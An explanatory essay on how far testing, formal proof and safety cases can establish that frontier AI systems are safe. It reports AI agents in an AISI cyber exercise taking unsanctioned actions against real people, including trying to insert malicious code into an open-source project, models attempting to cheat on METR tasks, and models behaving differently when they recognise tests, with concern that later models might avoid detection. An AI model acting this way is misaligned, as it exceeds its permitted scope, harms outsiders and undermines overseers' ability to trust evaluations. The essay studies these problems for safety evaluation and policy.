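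The figure of 1,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds people adopt to be conservative can backfire when used in further calculations. It recommends starting from what is already known and keeping the whole range of uncertainty. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after 3,000 clean runs, expect about one breach in 3,000 tasks, or some 330 a day. Someone with good reasons to think the model safe would expect fewer, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test.

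The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task often are not. METR reports that on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If breaches depended on the task at least as much, 3,000 runs made up of 500 tasks repeated six times would provide much less information than 3,000 independent runs. In the extreme case, where each task always has the same outcome, the evaluator would have only 500 independent results and the bound would rise to 0.6%.

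### The aircraft problem

Engineers faced these numbers long before anyone tested a language model. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this requirement, it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

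*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, calculates how long it would take to show by testing that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Butler and Finelli noted that, because of the cost, testers could rarely use more than ten copies.

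Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking how much confidence a tester gains from a period without failures. If the tester starts with no relevant knowledge and sees no failures in 1,000 hours, there is an even chance that the system will run for another 1,000 hours before it fails. To claim an even chance of a billion more hours, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without a failure. In their view, a tester can reach very high confidence after a feasible amount of testing only by starting with very strong beliefs, which need their own scientific basis.

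Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each repair tends to improve the system less than the last. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run very fast. If such a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, they put the expected testing time for the same target at 1.32 years. AI models may benefit from this to some extent, because a developer can run many copies in parallel, and a rich company might be able to afford three million short tests.

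Someone would still have to judge correctly, three million times, whether the model had done anything wrong. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), observing that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so the doubt had shifted to the test equipment and the method of telling right answers from wrong ones. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much confidence a decision requires. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

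Aircraft nevertheless fly with software that nobody has tested for a billion hours. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that certification at the time required a very low failure probability but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted another method that could not demonstrate it either. That method relied largely on good development practice, so a process standard was supporting a performance standard. Aviation could draw on decades of operating experience when deciding which practices to trust, whereas developers of frontier models have a few years of experience with practices that keep changing.

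### When use differs from the test

Even three million clean runs would support a bound only for tasks like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind the evaluator never thought of, and the model breaches a system in a fifth of them. The overall breach rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the bound from the 3,000 runs, even if the test was otherwise sound. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

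A model's ability also varies sharply between kinds of work. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) reported that the tasks a model could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software and research. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do it.

Malicious users make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might turn up once in a million random conversations, but a person who has found it can use it repeatedly and share it. The average failure rate among ordinary users reveals very little about that person's success rate. Evaluators therefore hire people to attack the model. This can uncover weaknesses, but it cannot put a statistical bound on how often attacks will succeed, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the attacks that people will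 invent.

Better tools can also change a model's behaviour after release. Evaluators have weeks to choose a scaffold, while customers have months to find a better one. Some customers will also connect the model to systems it wasn't tested with.

Developers also update their models. Littlewood and Strigini note that repairing safety-critical software may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. Confidence in the new version has to come from running it for a long time without trouble. A developer that updates a model every few weeks would have to repeat most of its testing each time, or find a good argument that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy therefore recommend that a standards body certify the developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather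 than a specific model at a specific time. They add that early evaluations provide only provisional confidence.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that models now distinguish evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Developers also report that their models' written reasoning, which evaluators read for clues to why a model acted as it did, is becoming harder to monitor.

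Running more tests does not help if the model recognises them as tests, because the results still show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. A good result also becomes ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle the matter, because it lacks the necessary access to the developer's internal systems.

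### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 AISI ran a single cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations outside the simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, but the human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

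Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty around a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. That interval would be a fair summary if AISI had drawn 122 independent runs from one well-defined population, but it didn't. The total combines seven models that behaved quite differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval or bound |
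|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Even if they all had the same rate, 44 runs without an incident could not exclude a rate of 7%, close to the overall figure of 8.2%. AISI had not set out to measure this tendency, so it had not planned a large enough sample.

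The runs were not independent either. Later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left online, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained series by a single agent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, since some agents acted the same way even with the instructions they needed.

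A confidence interval covers only sampling error under the conditions of a test. It does not indicate how the agents would behave with the filters switched on, with an explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone, or on ordinary customers' tasks, which are mostly less frustrating than a nearly impossible hacking challenge. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional scenario. Quoting 8% as the rate at which AI agents attack strangers therefore misuses the figure. The artificial setting is still not a reason to dismiss the incident, because the agents' targets were real people.

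### Tests that the models outgrow

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating task length to a model's success rate. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR (2026) expanded the collection in January 2026 to 228 tasks, 31 of which took a person eight hours or longer. In March, METR (2026) added that none took more than 30 hours, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the results provide little evidence of where its limit lies. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

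The measurement had become unstable by the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally counts an attempt to cheat as a failure, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the attempts to cheat raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Under a legal threshold of 40 hours, for example, the model would have fallen above or below the line depending on how METR scored the attempts to cheat.

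METR updated its measurements in November, adding tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. When they designed new AI evaluations, for example, METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but they are expensive to build and to time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

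Critics also argue that such tests make models look more capable than they are. Naam contends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. This gap matters for forecasts of when AI will replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about safety, since some dangerous tasks are tidy too and a model that breaks into a system on only one attempt in five can still do harm.

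Some errors come from the tests themselves. AISI's misconfigured prompts are one example, and METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026. METR also says it often has to restart runs because equipment breaks or a task needs fixing. These errors came to light because both organisations checked their work and published what they found. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that outsiders usually cannot check developers' safety claims in this way, because the developers withhold the prompts, scoring rules or model versions. They cite a 2025 transparency index, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with test questions. A model that has seen the questions in training may score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

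Faulty test tasks matter most when measuring the high levels of reliability that safety depends on. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it. If one task in 100 has a faulty scoring rule, a measured success rate of 50% is still roughly right, but the test cannot support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks.

### Evidence of danger

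One bad run is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and thousands of clean runs cannot rule it out. AISI could conclude that the behaviour it had seen was "possible, sustained, and new" without estimating how often it occurred. Tests of ability are likewise most useful when the model succeeds, because a model might hide a skill during a test, but faking one is much harder. If a model carries out a difficult attack on a simulated network, and reviewers have checked that it did not cheat, its developer can hardly claim that it lacks the skill.

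This suggests that lawmakers should attach the firmest consequences to failed tests. A dangerous result could oblige a developer to strengthen its security, restrict access or delay a release, while a clean result would only mean that those duties did not yet apply. AISI responded similarly to its own findings by requiring staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. However, such a rule gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, so it needs either minimum requirements for testing effort or an evaluator who has no stake in a clean result.

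Tests can also rank models. METR says it is somewhat less uncertain about the difference between two models than about either model alone, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But it sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above its predecessor. A regulator with few staff could use such a rough ranking to decide which models to examine first.

To address the residual risk, Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that society might set less stringent requirements for some systems at the beginning of their working life, as an open political decision about acceptable risk. A developer could limit a new model to 1,000 tasks a day and expand access as its record grows. At that limit, the bound from 3,000 clean runs allows about one breach a day instead of 1,000. Real use would then supply the representative sample that a laboratory cannot. But the public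 would bear the risk while the developer built up the record, and the record would be useful only if the developer noticed every breach. AISI's agents were active from 25 July on a system run by specialists, and the alarm came on 28 July from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch them.

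## What mathematical proof can show

A test covers some of the situations that a system may meet, while a proof can cover all of them. For example, the sum of any two even numbers is even because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) for any whole numbers *a* and *b*, so nobody has to check every pair, which would be impossible. Programs also follow exact rules, so mathematicians can prove statements about what a program will do on every input. A developer that could do this for an AI system could claim a failure rate of one in a billion without running billions of tests.

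*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for guaranteeing that AI systems are safe. Its 17 authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. Above some level of risk, they want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. They cite bridges as a precedent, since about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

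### World model, specification and verifier

The plan has three parts, all concerning the AI system's policy, which is its rule for choosing the next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and gives the probabilities of what happens next and of what the system then observes. When nobody knows the right probabilities, it can give a set of possible ones. The specification takes a policy and a world model and gives them a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system causes no harm for a year.

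The specification assigns a score ψ(π, *m*) to a policy π and a world model *m*. The verifier takes in the same policy and world model and calculates or estimates the score as a range of values, ideally with a proof that other people can check. The system qualifies if the range lies within permitted limits, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set by collective deliberation.

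A simple example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and starts with less than 80. A computer reads the level once a minute. If the reading is 80 litres or more, the computer opens a drain that removes 10 litres over the next minute. In the world model, between 0 and 5 litres flow in each minute, with no probabilities assigned to the amounts in that range. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

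The verifier can prove this by checking two cases. After a reading below 80 litres, at most 5 litres come in before the next reading, so the level stays below 85. After a reading between 80 and 85 litres, the drain removes 10 litres while at most 5 come in, so the level falls. The tank therefore never holds more than 85 litres, no matter how the inflow varies within its range.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so a level 3 world model does not correspond to a level 3 verifier. Fuzzing, in the last column, means feeding a system many automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail.

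| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carry hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people have made | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
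| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests that fill in a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they fit the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Fuzzing from the outside |
| 5 | None needed; the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
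| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

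Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which excludes nearly everything that evaluators of frontier models do now. A developer may mix levels within one system, for instance with a very rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people as the example treats the inflow, by listing everything they might do without assigning probabilities. That makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain. For example, a driverless car might have to stay parked to be safe whatever any pedestrian did.

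The higher levels of specification are also difficult. An appendix to the paper defines an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome worse than a "default" and some alternative event would have caused a better one. Much depends on the default. Someone who receives half the bonus she expected has suffered harm if the default is the expected bonus, but not if it is her ordinary salary. Applying the definition in a complex world model would be, in the paper's words, "to put it mildly, a challenge". Easier substitutes for harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking it once a capable system tries to satisfy them, because the system could also reduce complaints by silencing the people who make them.

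### Is proof the only path?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim than the larger group they later joined. They propose building powerful AI systems from proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips, laboratory machines and drones would not run without such a proof. An untrusted AI system could write both the code and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. One checker for a widely used proof language is about 300 lines long. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds.

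"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" describes building AGI to provably meet human-specified requirements as the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. That is close to true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. The paper later makes the much larger claim that this is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. The argument begins with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that the premises allow. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI might find that sequence, and a malicious one would use it.

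The last step is weaker than the others. A flaw can exist that nobody can exploit. Most encryption is breakable in principle by trying every key, and people rely on it because the search would take longer than the age of the universe. The security of widely used ciphers also rests on unproved mathematical assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro reply in effect that an intelligent adversary can manipulate every other kind of evidence. That is a good reason to prefer proof where it is available, but it doesn't show that all other evidence is worthless. Dalrymple and colleagues, including both men, recommend a portfolio that ranges from tests that take little effort to full proofs, and they expect partial successes to be useful.

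### Four ways to be wrong

The tank could still cause a flood after the proof. A burst pipe might pour in 20 litres a minute, so that the world model is wrong. The drain might empty into a neighbour's cellar, a harm that the specification doesn't mention. Or rust might jam the drain, so that the running system differs from the one in the proof. Let *e* be the upper limit on the probability of harm that the verifier proves within the world model. The full guarantee is then:

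P(harm) ≤ *e* + P(the world model is wrong) + P(the specification misses the harm) + P(the running system differs from the proved one)

This holds because harm can occur in only two cases. Either all three assumptions are true, and the proof limits the probability of harm to *e*, or at least one assumption is false. The probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of each assumption's probability of being false, whether or not the failures are independent.

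If *e* is one in a billion and each of the other three terms is one in a hundred, the bound is 0.000000001 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.030000001, or about 3%. Reducing *e* to zero would barely change the bound, while reducing one of the other terms from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 2.1%. The true probability of harm may be well below 3%, since most errors in a world model do not lead to a disaster, but nobody could honestly describe this system as having a one-in-a-billion risk. The proof does not cover the three larger terms, so a developer has to support them with other evidence, such as tests, inspections and the arguments in a safety case.

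The world-model term grows over time. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. A system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. They therefore suggest running a system for a limited period before verifying it again. They also propose monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a simple backup controller that takes over when the two disagree. These measures reduce the total more than a smaller *e* would.

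### A kernel with a proof

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows what proof can achieve for real software. A kernel is the core program that controls other programs' access to a computer's memory and devices, so an error in it can expose everything else on the machine. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published the main proof, which shows that about 8,700 lines of seL4's C code do only what a formal specification allows. Common kinds of fault, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, therefore cannot occur in that code. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured kernel prevents one program from altering another's data without permission.

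The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort "gargantuan". The rate was roughly two lines of code per person per working day. At that rate, a system of 10 million lines would need about 23,000 person-years, so engineers have mostly reserved such proofs for small, critical components.

The original proof assumed that the hardware worked as described, that the compiler translated the C code correctly, and that the start-up code and some hand-written low-level code were correct. Researchers later removed the compiler assumption for some processors by extending the proof to the compiled program. The hardware assumption is harder to remove. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the best-known technique, called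 Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. This violates the proof's assumption about the hardware, even though the code still matches its specification.

A similar approach could support the requirement that a model must not enter computer systems without authorisation. A developer could put a small permission layer between the model and the internet and prove that no request passes through unless it matches an approved list. The proof would hold whatever the model produced, so it would not need to involve the model's billions of parameters. Proving that the model will never try to break in is far beyond present methods. Tegmark and Omohundro say that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but that specification would not rule out the unauthorised use of a stolen password. Someone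 has to decide whose consent counts, whether permission to read a page extends to copying the whole database, and when the permission expires. The approved list may get these decisions wrong even if the layer is proven to enforce it.

### How far proofs reach into neural networks

A trained neural network is an exact mathematical function, so proofs about it are possible in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues note in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) that an ordinary network with an input of *L* bits always finishes its calculation. A checker could therefore try all 2^*L* inputs. But there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible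 inputs.

Practical verification tools reason about whole regions of inputs at once. Many networks behave like a linear function within each region, but the number of regions can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, which makes verification difficult. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with about 300 neurons. They proved, for example, that a network gives particular advice whenever another aircraft is within a certain range of positions. Such proofs are easier for collision avoidance than for language because position and speed are numbers and the right advice has an agreed definition.

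Later tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They usually prove that changing the pixels of one picture by a small amount will not change the network's label for it. Such a proof doesn't show whether the label was right or what would happen with a photograph from another angle. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger, and the properties that matter for them, such as never helping with a weapon, have no formal definition that can be applied to text. Nobody has proved such a property for a frontier model.

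Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose using networks to discover useful algorithms, converting those algorithms into ordinary code, and verifying the code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which software extracted a short program from a network that had learned to add, and his team then proved that the program correctly adds any numbers, though addition is a task programmers already know how to code. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that converting everything a capable system knows might require something as intelligent as AGI, and that by then it could be too late.

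The plan of Dalrymple and colleagues can check each output before it is used, without looking inside the network. A network might propose a schedule for a power grid, and the verifier would release it only with a proof that no line would overload. They observe that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays well, and a verifier needs only the rules. The approach works best where an output's consequences are easy to model, which is true of a power line but much less true of a conversation.

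### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. They start from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to any question about what a program does whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others, including whether a program ever harms people.

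*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) shows that no perfect checker can tell whether any given program will harm humans. If such a checker existed, it could be applied to a program that runs a second program in isolation and does something harmful if the second one ever stops. The first program causes harm exactly when the second one stops, so checking the first for harm would also determine whether the second stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this in general, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

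The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every program. Engineers can still prove things about many particular programs, as they did with seL4. A checker can also reject any program it cannot prove safe. This means rejecting some harmless programs, which is inconvenient but consistent with the proof. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, the developer must supply the safety proof, so the checker only has to confirm that each step is valid.

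Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should build provable systems from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones afterwards. If the basic components have a safety property and the ways of combining them preserve it, all of the infinitely many systems that can be built from them have it too. They also describe a filter that examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system is aligned by construction, to the extent that the filter's test is correct. They say the main practical difficulty is defining that test.

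The filter works only if the model finishes its calculation. A limit on output length can ensure that a language model on its own finishes, but an agent calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues would require the whole system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, though they stress that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned. This requirement makes the system's properties decidable in theory, but checking them might still take far too long. A test of single outputs can also miss harm that builds up over many steps, each of which looks harmless on its own.

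Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train scheduling, but argued that a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. Restricting it, they argued, would defeat the purpose of building it, which is to help with problems such as epidemics and climate change. This is a better objection than the theorem, but it assumes that a system able to run any program must also be free to take any action. A web browser runs programs written by strangers, and those programs can calculate anything, but the browser limits which files they can access. A proof that the browser enforces these limits would cover every program it runs. It would not rule out harm through the permitted channels, such as a persuasive lie on the screen.

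Yampolskiy (2020) goes further in *On Controllability of AI*, claiming that even if someone could build a safe system, no one could prove it safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's observation that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. Goertzel's point is fair, but it concerns one term of the bound, the chance that the world model is wrong, which was never zero. Unpredictable behaviour is also compatible with a proof that the behaviour stays within limits. For example, we can be sure that a strong chess program's next move will be legal even though we can't predict what it will be.

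### Objections from engineering

The practical objections are more serious. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Its example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail through certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the lander would reach the ground intact. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson knows of no physical system in current use that comes with a proof of what it will do in the world.

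He also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to predict its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells of a more complicated kind. The model would also need accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likened the demand to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

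A reader commenting on the essay objected that the actual proposals were narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This is a reasonable correction, since a machine can compare a sequence with a list without simulating a human body. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that system. The narrow version avoids the problem of the world model by accepting a weaker specification, which does not cover new pathogens that are not on the list.

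Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, and the verifier can account for it by giving a weaker guarantee when the model is less reliable. This avoids overstating safety, but for a very complex problem the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. Second, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is an advantage, though explicit assumptions can still be false. Third, they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But a model good enough for an attack may not be enough to prove safety, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along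 the way, while a proof has to cover every plan.

Dickson's last objection would matter most to a regulator. Suppose a company publishes a valid proof that its chatbot is safe. A customer who uses the chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system described in the proof. Even with physical access to the machine, inspectors would have to confirm that its circuits match the design and hide nothing extra. The hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose would not run unproved code, but inspectors would have to check that hardware too. A proof can spare a regulator from trusting the developer's mathematics, but someone still has to inspect the machines in the data centre.

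### AI-written proofs and ARIA's programme

Advances in AI have weakened one old objection, that proofs take too much work to write. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that an OpenAI system in 2020 could prove 56.5% of the theorems in a large machine-readable collection, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% two years later. Even Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with theorem proving. By 2026, AI systems were writing long proofs that a small program could check, so nobody had to trust the system that wrote them. If this works as well for large programs as for mathematics, a proof like seL4's might no longer take decades of labour, and a developer could prove a program again after every update.

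Making proofs easier to produce mainly reduces *e* and extends verification to more software. It does not show whether the specification captures the harm. A checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, and it will accept a proof of any statement from contradictory assumptions. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping to find gaps. Getting the specification right matters more as proofs become easier to produce, because a mistake in one line could pass unnoticed into thousands of proved programs.

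The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is the *Safeguarded AI* programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the British government. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when he wrote the 2024 paper. The programme began with £59 million and aimed to develop safety standards for transformational AI. One strand would build a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. Another would develop the machine learning to go with it. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists £18 million for a single team to lead the main phase of the machine learning strand.

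ARIA stopped that competition shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that the programme's leaders had come to think they would probably select nobody. They also expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the required abilities soon, which made a dedicated team less valuable. The decision relied on this expectation that general progress in AI would largely solve the proof-writing part of the problem. ARIA put its effort into expanding the tools instead, and Dalrymple handed over leadership of the programme.

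*Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis by its new director, Ammann, concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, according to ARIA. The programme now aims to give AI-produced code, control systems and models quantitative guarantees of correctness, and to demonstrate this in areas such as secure software, electricity grids and clinical trial design. ARIA is also backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to systems for containing AI agents. ARIA expects to fund a few more projects through an open call.

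The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Companies want general-purpose models, and the talk argues that a plan to build only verified tools would lose to them commercially. ARIA's new focus is consistent with the talk's support for verified software. Such software could leave a misbehaving model with fewer computers to break into, and a verified container could limit what the model reaches, but neither would make the model easier to predict.

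## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

A verified container, like those in ARIA's programme, would give a developer strong evidence about one part of a system. The decision to release a model also depends on test results, network security, the staff who monitor the model and the customers who use it. A safety case brings all this together in a written argument, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports each conclusion and challenge the weak points. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to deployment in a given context, so a case for a model that drafts letters in a hospital office would not justify letting the same model order drugs.

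Companies can use safety cases for their own decisions, and governments can demand them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) bases both uses on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

### How to build a case

A safety case has one claim at the top, the claims it depends on below that, and the evidence for each of those at the bottom. Engineers often draw this structure as a flow chart in a standard format called goal structuring notation, and some add a probability to each box.

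*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to catastrophes caused by AI. The developer's main claim is that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. The developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the people and ordinary software around the models. It then defines catastrophe as specific outcomes, such as someone stealing the model's weights. It also justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that customers who can retrain the model will obey the terms of service.

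A large deployment may involve millions of copies of a model, so the developer next divides it into smaller subsystems, such as one agent and the software that monitors it. The developer argues that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, then considers what several subsystems could do together. This last step is easy to neglect, but an agent that stores passwords and an agent that browses the web might each be harmless until they exchange messages.

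Approval based on a safety case should also expire. Clymer and colleagues would have the regulator reassess the system before renewing approval, much as operators in other industries renew their certificates. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case and to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the argument.

### Four types of argument

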